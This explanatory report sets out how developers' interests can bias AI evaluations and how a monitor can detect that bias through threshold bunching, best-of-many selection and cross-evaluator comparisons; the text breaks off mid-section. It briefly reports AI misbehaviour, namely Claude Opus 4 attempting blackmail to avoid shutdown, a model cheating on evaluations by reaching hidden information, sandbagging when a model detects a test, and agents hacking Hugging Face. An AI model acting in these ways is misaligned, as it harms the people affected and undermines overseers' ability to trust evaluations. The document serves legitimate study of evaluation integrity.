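# Monitoring the evaluators of AI systems for bias toward developers

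## How AI systems are assessed and where developers' interests enter

Assessing an AI system means giving it tasks, grading what it does, and drawing a conclusion from the grades. Some assessments measure general ability, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or planning work with viruses, or for bad conduct, such as deceiving a user. Developers do much of this work themselves, and outside organisations do some of it. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Customers, investors and regulators use them too, mostly because they cannot check a model's abilities themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls such a product a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose quality the buyer has to take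 on trust.

An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that produces or grades results. An AI grader is an AI model that scores another model's output. Many evaluators depend on developers for money, access to models or future work, and so have a reason to please them. Whether this biases their assessments is an empirical question for a monitor, which is a person, body or piece of software that watches evaluators for bias and does not assess AI systems itself. Assessments give evaluators many opportunities to favour developers, and a monitor needs to know where these arise.

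### From test items to a published verdict

The assessment pipeline, which runs from choosing test items to publishing a verdict, usually starts inside the company that develops the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes internal teams testing a model in two stages, one for what it can do and one for whether its safeguards hold, with outsiders confirming or supplementing either stage.

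In a hypothetical case where nobody says anything false, a nonprofit has agreed to test a new model before release for its ability to guide a novice through laboratory work with viruses. The developer has promised stricter safeguards if the model answers more than half the questions correctly, so it would like a low score.

The nonprofit has 600 candidate questions and time for 300. Some test bench skills that people rarely write down, which models do poorly on, and others test published protocols, which models do well on. A fair test includes both kinds, but no rule sets the proportions, so the nonprofit could lower the score by choosing more bench-skill questions and still defend its selection. In real assessments, the developer often has a say in the scope. In 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at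 OpenAI, meaning cases where models act against their developers' intentions. The first phase that OpenAI agreed to covers only its largest training run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

The next step is the set-up, which covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, and whether its safeguards are on. With safeguards on, the virology model will refuse many questions, and each refusal counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its outside testers in biology and cybersecurity had tried models both with and without safeguards. An evaluator with both results still has to choose which to present first.

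The set-up of a test can greatly affect its result. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, from the data company Scale AI, reported notably different results from a similar test. Scale's version was text only, whereas Anthropic's model had operated a simulated desktop, and Anthropic's prompt had stated that every alternative to blackmail was impossible or had already failed. Scale's staff also had to rewrite their fictional emails several times before the model's reasoning stopped mentioning that the scenario looked like a test. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, lead author of the Anthropic study, openly described how the researchers closed off the model's other options one by one, for instance by adding a line that put the chief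 executive on a plane. They wanted to find out the worst the model might do, but an evaluator who wanted a reassuring result could shape the scenario just as freely.

When the evaluator runs the test, a model that gets one attempt at each question looks weaker than the same model with ten, and an evaluator with a week finds fewer ways of drawing out an ability than one with a month. The developer commonly sets the timetable, and in a test for dangerous capabilities, a short timetable by itself favours the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a disclosure by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio about its test of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio got four, after cutting back what it meant to test. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio made the disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs at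 least twenty.

When an answer describes the right procedure but gives one wrong temperature, whether it passes depends on how strict the grading rubric is. If an AI model does the grading, the choice of model can also influence the result, since such models can give higher scores to text from their own model family.

After the first grading, an adjudicator settles any results that are disputed, doubtful or appealed. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by getting at hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. There are decent arguments for counting such a run as a success, as a failure, or not at all. Excluding successful runs that involved cheating lowers the model's score on a dangerous-capability test, even though the ability to find hidden answers may itself be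 a concern.

Suppose the virology test has three parts of 100 questions each, and the model scores 30%, 40% and 71%. The average, 47%, is under the line, but the highest score is well over it. An evaluator who thinks an attacker needs every part will prefer to use the average, or even the minimum, while one who thinks a single strong area is dangerous enough will prefer the maximum. On ordinary benchmarks, companies tend to favor higher scores. Dave and colleagues model this public reporting in a computer simulation of the market for evaluations, where a published score can never fall.

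A score of 47% on a 300-question test is below a threshold of 50%, but chance alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 52%. An evaluator could truthfully report either that the estimate is below the threshold or that they cannot rule out a true value above it, and the two reports lead to different decisions.

Developers' interests can also enter at the last stage, publication. Developers usually summarise outside results in a system card, the report they issue with a new model, which may include little detail on how the evaluators reached those results. A summary may give the average and leave out the 71% figure. Developers can also withhold information through redaction. In November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, after Anthropic had removed much of the supporting detail. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a post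 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers outside the company cannot tell.

### Which way the developer wants the score to go

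Developers want high scores on capability benchmarks, because those scores help sell the product. They also want high scores on safety tests, which might measure how reliably a model tells the truth or refuses harmful requests. But they want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, since a high score can bring delay and costly safeguards. Half-hearted prompting, which tends to lower scores, therefore hurts the developer on a mathematics benchmark but helps it on the virology test. A monitor who looks only for inflated scores will miss the second case.

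Which direction of bias favours a developer is sometimes debatable. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of profiting from alarm about AI, arguing that stories of doom raise the value of its shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the charge without evaluating it. If Bass were right, a frightening result might benefit a developer. Monitors need to record which direction would favour the developer, and why, before looking at any scores, because otherwise they can read bias into a departure in either direction.

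A low score on a dangerous-capability test may also result from the model's behavior rather than the evaluator's. Some models deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator may then honestly report a score that is too low.

### What a score is made of

In Dave and colleagues' simulation a benchmark score has two ingredients. One is the model's capabilities, weighted by what the benchmark rewards, and the other is random noise, whose variance falls as the number of items grows. Their evaluator plays no favourites. Real ones may, and they also differ in strictness, so a monitor needs two further terms:

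score = true quality + evaluator severity + evaluator-by-developer term + noise

or, for evaluator *e* and developer *d*,

$$S_{ed} = Q_d + V_e + B_{ed} + \varepsilon$$

True quality, $Q_d$, is the score the developer's model deserves on this test. Severity, $V_e$, is how strict the evaluator is toward all systems; on a scale where higher means better, a strict evaluator has a negative value. The term $B_{ed}$ is whatever the evaluator adds or takes away for this developer beyond that general strictness. It is developer-favouring bias when it shifts the score in the direction the developer would want, which means a positive value on a capability benchmark or a safety test and a negative one on a dangerous-capability test. Noise, $\varepsilon$, is everything that varies by chance, including which questions are chosen, randomness in the model's answers, and markers' occasional mistakes. Averaging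 over many items reduces noise but doesn't remove bias, because bias is systematic.

Drift is a change over time in how an evaluator scores work of the same quality. An evaluator who gave a set of answers 64 points in March and would give the same answers 68 in September has drifted. A change that applies to everyone's work is a change in severity, while one that applies only to one developer's work is a change in the third term and may be the start of a bias.

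Suppose a single evaluator gives developer A's model 72 on a capability benchmark and developer B's model 64, over so many questions that noise hardly matters. A's model may be eight points better, or the two may be equally good and the evaluator may be adding eight points for A. Any mixture of these explanations fits the scores just as well. In symbols, adding any number *c* to $Q_A$ and subtracting it from $B_{eA}$ leaves every score this evaluator gives A unchanged. More scores of the same kind will not help, because $Q_A$ and $B_{eA}$ enter each one only as a sum.

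Distinguishing an evaluator's bias from a real difference in quality requires information beyond that evaluator's scores, such as work of known quality or a second evaluator. If the first evaluator scores model A above model B and the second gives both models 66, true quality cannot explain the disagreement, since both evaluators saw the same models. Either the first leans toward A or the second leans toward B. But if both lean toward A by the same amount, their scores will match and comparing them will not expose the bias.

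The model has two other limitations. An evaluator whose living depends on the AI industry as a whole may be lenient toward every developer, and comparing developers will not reveal this because the leniency is part of the severity term. The model also covers only the steps up to the combined score, so it cannot detect a later redaction or a generous reading of a threshold, since neither changes the scores.

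### Who pays, who opens the door, who may publish

FrontierMath led many people in the field to look at funding. The research group Epoch AI launched this benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only at about that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership sooner. He said OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-back set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the benchmark.

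In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%, lower than OpenAI's December figure. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. OpenAI had tested a different model, may have allowed it more computing time, and used a different version of the problem set. Epoch also published the lower figure despite having taken OpenAI's money. Such a tie is a reason to check for bias, but it does not prove bias.

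Such ties were common by late 2026. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It states that no payment depends on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but an assessor may still hope to be invited back. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that it receives model access and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR wrote in one of its reports, quoted by NPR, that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

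Access may matter more than money, because evaluators cannot assess a system without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test requires. The paper calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider, and can repeat the tests and sustain the work. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, design authority without infrastructure authority never brought more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the study measured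 the capacity to act independently, not whether scores were biased. It is still relevant to METR's free usage, because it counts credits from a provider as only partial control, given that the provider can withdraw them.

Outside evaluators' rights to publish vary. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, assessors must submit their work for written approval before publication, and confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and only those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report. A company with a veto can bias the public record without altering any finding, by approving favorable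 results and withholding the rest. These terms alone don't show that either company has done so. That would require comparing what evaluators submitted with what was published.

People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with such staff. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the companies' hiring of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and industry, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical American professor's salary in philosophy, politics or economics. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety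 consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the needed expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. He is surely right, and a rule barring everyone with a past connection would leave few people able to do the work.

Equity is the most indirect tie. The philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz holds a stake in Anthropic through a foundation, and Bass traced a connection from that stake, through related charities, to METR. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities, said that the shares did not go to his organisation. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that has investigated OpenAI. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next, larger wave of such funding depended on two AI companies' stock market listings.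 An evaluator funded this way has some financial interest in the industry's share prices, even if no developer ever pays it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluator organisations share board members, staff and a funding base in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a long-standing interest in AI risk. His essay is a polemic, and shared funders might make evaluators harsh as easily as lenient. The overlap matters to a monitor because a second evaluator helps only if its leanings differ from the first one's, and two organisations with the same backers and former colleagues may not differ enough.

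### Embedded evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and their report revealed the scale of the attack. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that day, offering what he called "employee-like access".

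On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the consulting firm's staff would be able to observe models during training and talk directly to employees, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Also on September 18, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, including that they have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does have such business with Anthropic, since NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators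 To Test AI Safety* describes a multiyear partnership to deploy AI at other companies, with 30,000 people to be trained on Anthropic's Claude. Neither company addressed the conflict in its press release.

The arrangement with METR is stronger on paper. Since October 15, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data and some details of model architecture. They can also say publicly whether they think a redaction is justified.

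OpenAI's version came on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it far narrower than what Altman had promised. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

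Between the promise and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's reporting in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers called the stated reasons pretexts and said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Wang was access to an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access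 for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI denied all of this. It said the three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

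The public record does not show who is right. Either way, employees who think that talking to an outsider could get them fired will say less in interviews, and an evaluator who relies on those interviews may make the company look better than it is. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI did not, and METR was among the four assessors in November.

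## What the distribution of scores can show

A single score cannot separate quality from bias, but a large collection of scores can show signs of bias. If an evaluator nudges results over a threshold, there will be too few scores just below it and too many just above. When a developer publishes only its best attempts, the scores tend to fall when someone tests the model again. A monitor can look for these patterns without knowing how good the models are, though all of them can also have innocent causes.

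### Clustering at a threshold

Suppose an evaluator has run a long series of dangerous-capability tests, each with a threshold above which the developer must add safeguards. Seventeen results landed within ten points of their thresholds, 15 of them just below and 2 just above. The developers wanted low scores, so "below" is the favourable side. If a result that close were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of 15 or more below would be

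$$\frac{\binom{17}{15}+\binom{17}{16}+\binom{17}{17}}{2^{17}}=\frac{136+17+1}{131{,}072}\approx\frac{1}{850}$$

If 15 results fall just below a danger threshold and 2 just above it, that would be strong evidence of bias if the two sides were equally likely, but often they are not. Most models may score far below the threshold, with fewer at each higher score, so even near the threshold more results would fall below it than above. If this alone puts 70% of nearby results below, a split of 15 to 2 or worse happens about once in 13 times. Coarse scoring can have the same effect. A test of 20 questions yields only multiples of 5%, so if safeguards apply above 50%, the range from 40% to 60% contains three possible scores on the safe side and two on the other. If all five are equally likely, a split of 15 to 2 or worse happens about once in 81 times.

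A monitor could look only at results very close to the line, where the slope matters less, but would then have very few of them. The alternative is to estimate the slope. The economist Justin McCrary published the best-known density test in 2008. It sorts the scores into narrow bins, fits a smooth line to the bin heights separately on each side of the threshold, and compares the two fitted heights at the threshold itself:

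$$\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-}$$

Here $f^{+}$ is the height of the distribution just above the threshold and $f^{-}$ is its height just below. A distribution that passes smoothly through the threshold gives a value near zero, however steep it is. In the dangerous-capability example, a clearly negative value would be the warning sign.

A bunching estimator also estimates how many results moved. The analyst fits a curve to the distribution, leaving out the scores near the threshold, and uses the curve to predict how many results should fall there. The excess on the favourable side is the actual count minus the predicted count. If evaluators moved results across the threshold, the other side should have a shortage of about the same size.

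### The New York Regents exams

The most detailed example comes from schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied the Regents Examinations, which New York high school students must pass to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the most important cutoffs were 55 and 65. For most of the period studied, teachers graded papers from their own school. The rules also required regrading any mathematics or science paper that first scored between 60 and 64.

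Dee and colleagues studied about 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the range of scores that teachers might have changed, which they had worked out beforehand from the grading rules. That range usually ended at the cutoff in mathematics, but it ran a few points past the cutoff in English, where one more point on an essay typically adds four to the final score. There were far fewer exams just below the cutoffs than the curve predicted, and more at or just above them. The shortage and the excess were about the same size. They estimated that teachers had inflated the scores on about 6% of all the exams, and on about 44% of those within reach of a cutoff.

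Correction of honest mistakes in the second grading probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have moved some papers down as well as up and would have had no reason to stop exactly at 65. Exams for younger pupils in the same city, which the state graded centrally, showed no jump at their cutoffs. The spike alone only suggests that graders inflated scores, and the best evidence came when the rules changed. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers just below the cutoffs, and the inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading and the inflation disappeared, which is hard to explain unless the earlier graders had caused it.

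Money does not seem to have motivated teachers to inflate scores. In an experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam results, the participating schools inflated 41% of the papers within reach of passing, and the comparison schools 44%. The rate had been higher, at 60%, before the city and federal governments began judging schools by these exams. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. If that is right, a monitor of AI evaluators should also check those who take no money from developers, because people may be generous to colleagues they know and like. The monitor should also record who did the grading. Past inflation in a subject strongly predicted later inflation when the same teachers stayed, but predicted almost nothing when they had all left.

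As Dee and colleagues point out, the method measures only the extra inflation at the cutoff. A teacher who added three points to every paper would shift the whole curve without creating a jump, as would an evaluator of AI systems who was slightly lenient throughout. The method also works only if the evaluator knows roughly where a result stands relative to the cutoff before it becomes final. Where that holds, the pattern can appear outside schools. Pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, clustered just below the legal limit.

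### Publishing the best of many attempts

A published score can mislead even when every grade is fair. Suppose a developer has *N* versions of a model, all equally good, and an evaluator measures each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The developer publishes only the highest score. On average that score exceeds the true quality by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N)\right]=\sigma\, m_N$$

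where $m_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The gain grows quickly at first and then slowly. In a dangerous-capability test the developer would publish the lowest score instead, and the error would be just as large in the other direction. Noise averages out to zero only if nobody chooses among the results.

Versions of one model usually resemble each other, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. If a fixed set of questions happens to be easy, all the versions' scores rise together, and the developer can gain only from the luck that differs between versions. If the noise in any two versions' scores has correlation ρ, the gain shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_N$. With a correlation of 0.56, the best of 27 versions scores about 1.3 standard deviations too high rather than 2.0.

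When only the best score from several versions is published, that score tends to fall closer to the model's true performance on retesting, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to fresh data. A single drop is weak evidence of this selection, so a monitor would check whether one developer's first published scores fall by more, on average, than those of developers who submitted a single version.

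### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into a rating for each AI model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. By 2025 developers and the press treated the site's leaderboard as the standard ranking of chatbots.

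*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. In data they collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

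*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to test how much luck could contribute, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals reached about 21 points either way, so the gap was well within chance. LMArena, which operates the site, made this point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The point is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may keep the higher of two scores benefits from chance. Intervals that wide imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that excess.

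The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may well reflect a real difference between the versions. LMArena argued that a good benchmark is meant to help developers find their best version, which is reasonable to the extent that the versions really differ. But the practice can be unfair if only some developers can use it. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer could try several versions and choose the best.

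The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures cannot both describe one simulation, because the gain rises with the number of versions. LMArena objected that the simulation relied on an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. LMArena probably has the stronger argument about size, but 11 points is not trivial on a leaderboard where four models fit within 17 points.

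LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it published a score only for the model a developer released. The blogger Simon Willison quoted that statement and found it disappointing. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent selection, because a developer can look at the private scores before deciding which version to release.

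Some of this has since changed. LMArena, now called Arena, had promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its rules of April 30, 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), extend this to any model that had an anonymous test. They mark its score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but give no number. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that rule. Developers can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but they can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, for instance at three. The rules do neither.

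Trying many versions of a model now takes less time. Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval replaces human voters with a model trained on their past votes and ranks a new model in under an hour. Arena suggests using it to shortlist candidates from a large pool before live testing. If the final rating is based on new human votes, it excludes the luck that helped a candidate make the shortlist, but a first-day AutoEval score would still include that luck. Arena also has a commercial tie to the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced that it sells evaluations to AI developers and that this business had reached an annual rate of over $30 million by December 2025.

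An outsider usually can't find out how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how alike the versions were, so they use a range of assumed correlations. In their scenarios, 27 related versions increase the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

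The correlation has to be calculated from the score used for the ranking, and it may be much lower than the versions' agreement on individual questions suggests. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions pooled, but 0.46 for the average of the two tests. The average gives equal weight to a small mathematics test and a general-knowledge test ten times as long, and most of the noise comes from the mathematics test.

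They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. Of the 394 leads that one model held over the next, only three passed an ordinary significance test, even with no allowance for hidden versions. The top model's lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden versions under their simpler calculation but only eight under a stricter one, so it would not hold up if the search had been as large as Meta's. For the other 391 leads, the number of hidden versions hardly matters, since chance alone could explain them. A monitor should probably check whether chance could explain a lead before accusing anyone of selection.

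### Spread, judged answers and missing results

An evaluator who has settled on the answer a developer wants may stop giving surprising scores, which reduces the spread of results. But even honestly reported scores should vary by chance. If a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, its scores on freshly drawn sets of 300 should have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. If an evaluator's reported scores vary by only half a point, someone is probably smoothing them or choosing among them. Smaller reductions in spread are hard to establish. With ten results before a suspected change and ten after, the standard deviation has to fall by about half before an ordinary test at the 5% level detects it. Spread also shrinks naturally as models approach a perfect score, and at 95% correct the expected standard deviation is only 1.3 points.

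Many tests combine answers that a person or AI grader judges with answers that a program checks, such as multiple-choice questions or code that must run. An evaluator has more room to be generous in the judged part. If a developer's judged score rises from 61 to 72 while its machine-checked score rises from 60 to 63, the gap has grown from one point to nine. The model may have become better at writing explanations, or the grader may have become more lenient. But if each part has 150 questions and the questions are new each time, the change in the gap has a standard error of about eight points, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance. Reusing questions reduces the noise, as long as the developer hasn't seen them.

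The Regents data offer some support for this signal. Inflation was lower in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions carry more weight, than in English and history, though Dee and colleagues cautioned that they could not rule out other differences between the subjects as the cause. They also found smaller jumps at the cutoffs in a chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. Objective questions are a useful comparison only if the evaluator cannot alter the answers or the marks.

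Results can also go unpublished. The simplest check is to list the tests that a developer reported for its last model and those that its competitors report now, and see which are missing from the new model's results. If a benchmark disappears just when a new model might do badly on it, there is reason to ask why, though the benchmark may have become too easy to be worth running.

Incomplete public records limit what the distribution of scores can show. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings,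 while the outsiders' gave about 17% of them. No benchmark's record linked to a preregistration, a public statement of the planned test made before anyone runs it. Without one, a monitor cannot tell whether someone withheld a result or never ran the test.

### Reported scores and independent re-runs

The most direct check is to rerun a developer's test and compare the scores. Epoch AI did this for o3 on FrontierMath and got a score far below OpenAI's, but the test conditions differed, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

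Scores from different organisations can rarely be compared, because Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. The share of results that came only from developers was highest for tests of agents (15%) and general ability (12.5%), and was under 1% for safety benchmarks. The researchers could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

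That is a lot of disagreement, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the count doesn't show which score was higher. The threshold also isn't adjusted for sampling noise, and the organisations often used different settings. To check whether one side tends to report higher scores, a monitor would subtract the re-run score from the developer's in every case and count the positive and negative differences. If all 94 cases had compared a developer's score with an outsider's, and neither side tended to report higher scores, the developer's would be higher in about 47 of them. On ordinary capability benchmarks, 57 or more would begin to look like a pattern, provided the cases were independent.

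Even a consistent pattern would have several possible explanations. Developers know how to get the best performance from their own models and can use more computing per question. They may also have published the highest score from several honest runs. Independent re-runs would then score lower on average without any misconduct in the grading. A useful re-run therefore needs the same version of the model, the same settings and, ideally, the developer's own record of how many times it ran the test.

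### Innocent explanations and small numbers

Scores can rise because models have improved or because the evaluator has become more lenient, and the rise looks the same in both cases. Training for the test is harder to classify. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider developers who never see the actual questions but know what kinds of task a public benchmark contains, and who train for those at the expense of others. The resulting score is accurate for that test but overstates general ability, even though the evaluator has done nothing wrong. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks gives a developer no reason to improve at anything outside it, and they recommend drawing tasks at random from a private pool. The benefit fades over repeated rounds as developers learn which tasks tend to come up, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task. If a model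 does well on public tasks but poorly on similar private ones, that suggests training for the test more than a lenient grader.

Scores can cluster just below a threshold even when the evaluator is unbiased. A careful developer may stop training, or remove dangerous material from the training data, before a model reaches the threshold. It may also set the threshold slightly above the score it expects from its next model. The monitor can check when the developer set the threshold and whether the first grades already clustered below it, before any adjudicator saw them. It can also repeat the test at arbitrary scores, such as 40% or 60%, that have no consequences attached. Jumps there would suggest that something in the scoring scale causes them.

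The biggest problem is that there are too few results. Dee and colleagues had 1.6 million exams, whereas a handful of companies release a few frontier models a year. Suppose an evaluator's bias puts 70% of the results near a threshold on the favourable side, instead of 50%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a monitor needs about 37 results near a threshold. An evaluator who tests four models a year against three thresholds each, and finds a quarter of the results near a threshold, would produce about three such results a year, so the monitor would have to wait more than twelve years. With only 17 results, the monitor would miss a bias of this size about three times in five. Successive versions of one model also tend to score alike, so 17 results may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones.

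Checking more evaluators and thresholds raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 100 combinations of evaluator and threshold, each with 17 results near the threshold. Even if every evaluator were fair and results were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be about a one in nine chance that at least one combination showed a split of 15 to 2 or worse. Pooling the results of many evaluators into a single test avoids this problem and increases statistical power, but a positive finding would apply to the evaluators as a group and would not identify which were responsible.

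## Comparing one evaluator's treatment of different developers

When several evaluators grade the same developers' models, a monitor can check whether one of them treats a developer better than the others do. The monitor doesn't have to assume how an honest evaluator's scores would be distributed, but the result depends heavily on who the other evaluators are.

### A difference of differences

Suppose evaluator X grades runs on a capability benchmark, where a run is one attempt by a model at one task. X passes 62% of developer A's runs and 50% of developer B's. A panel of other evaluators passes 55% of A's and 51% of B's. X puts A ahead by 12 points and the panel puts A ahead by 4, so X leans toward A by 8 points relative to the panel:

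$$(62-50)-(55-51)=8$$

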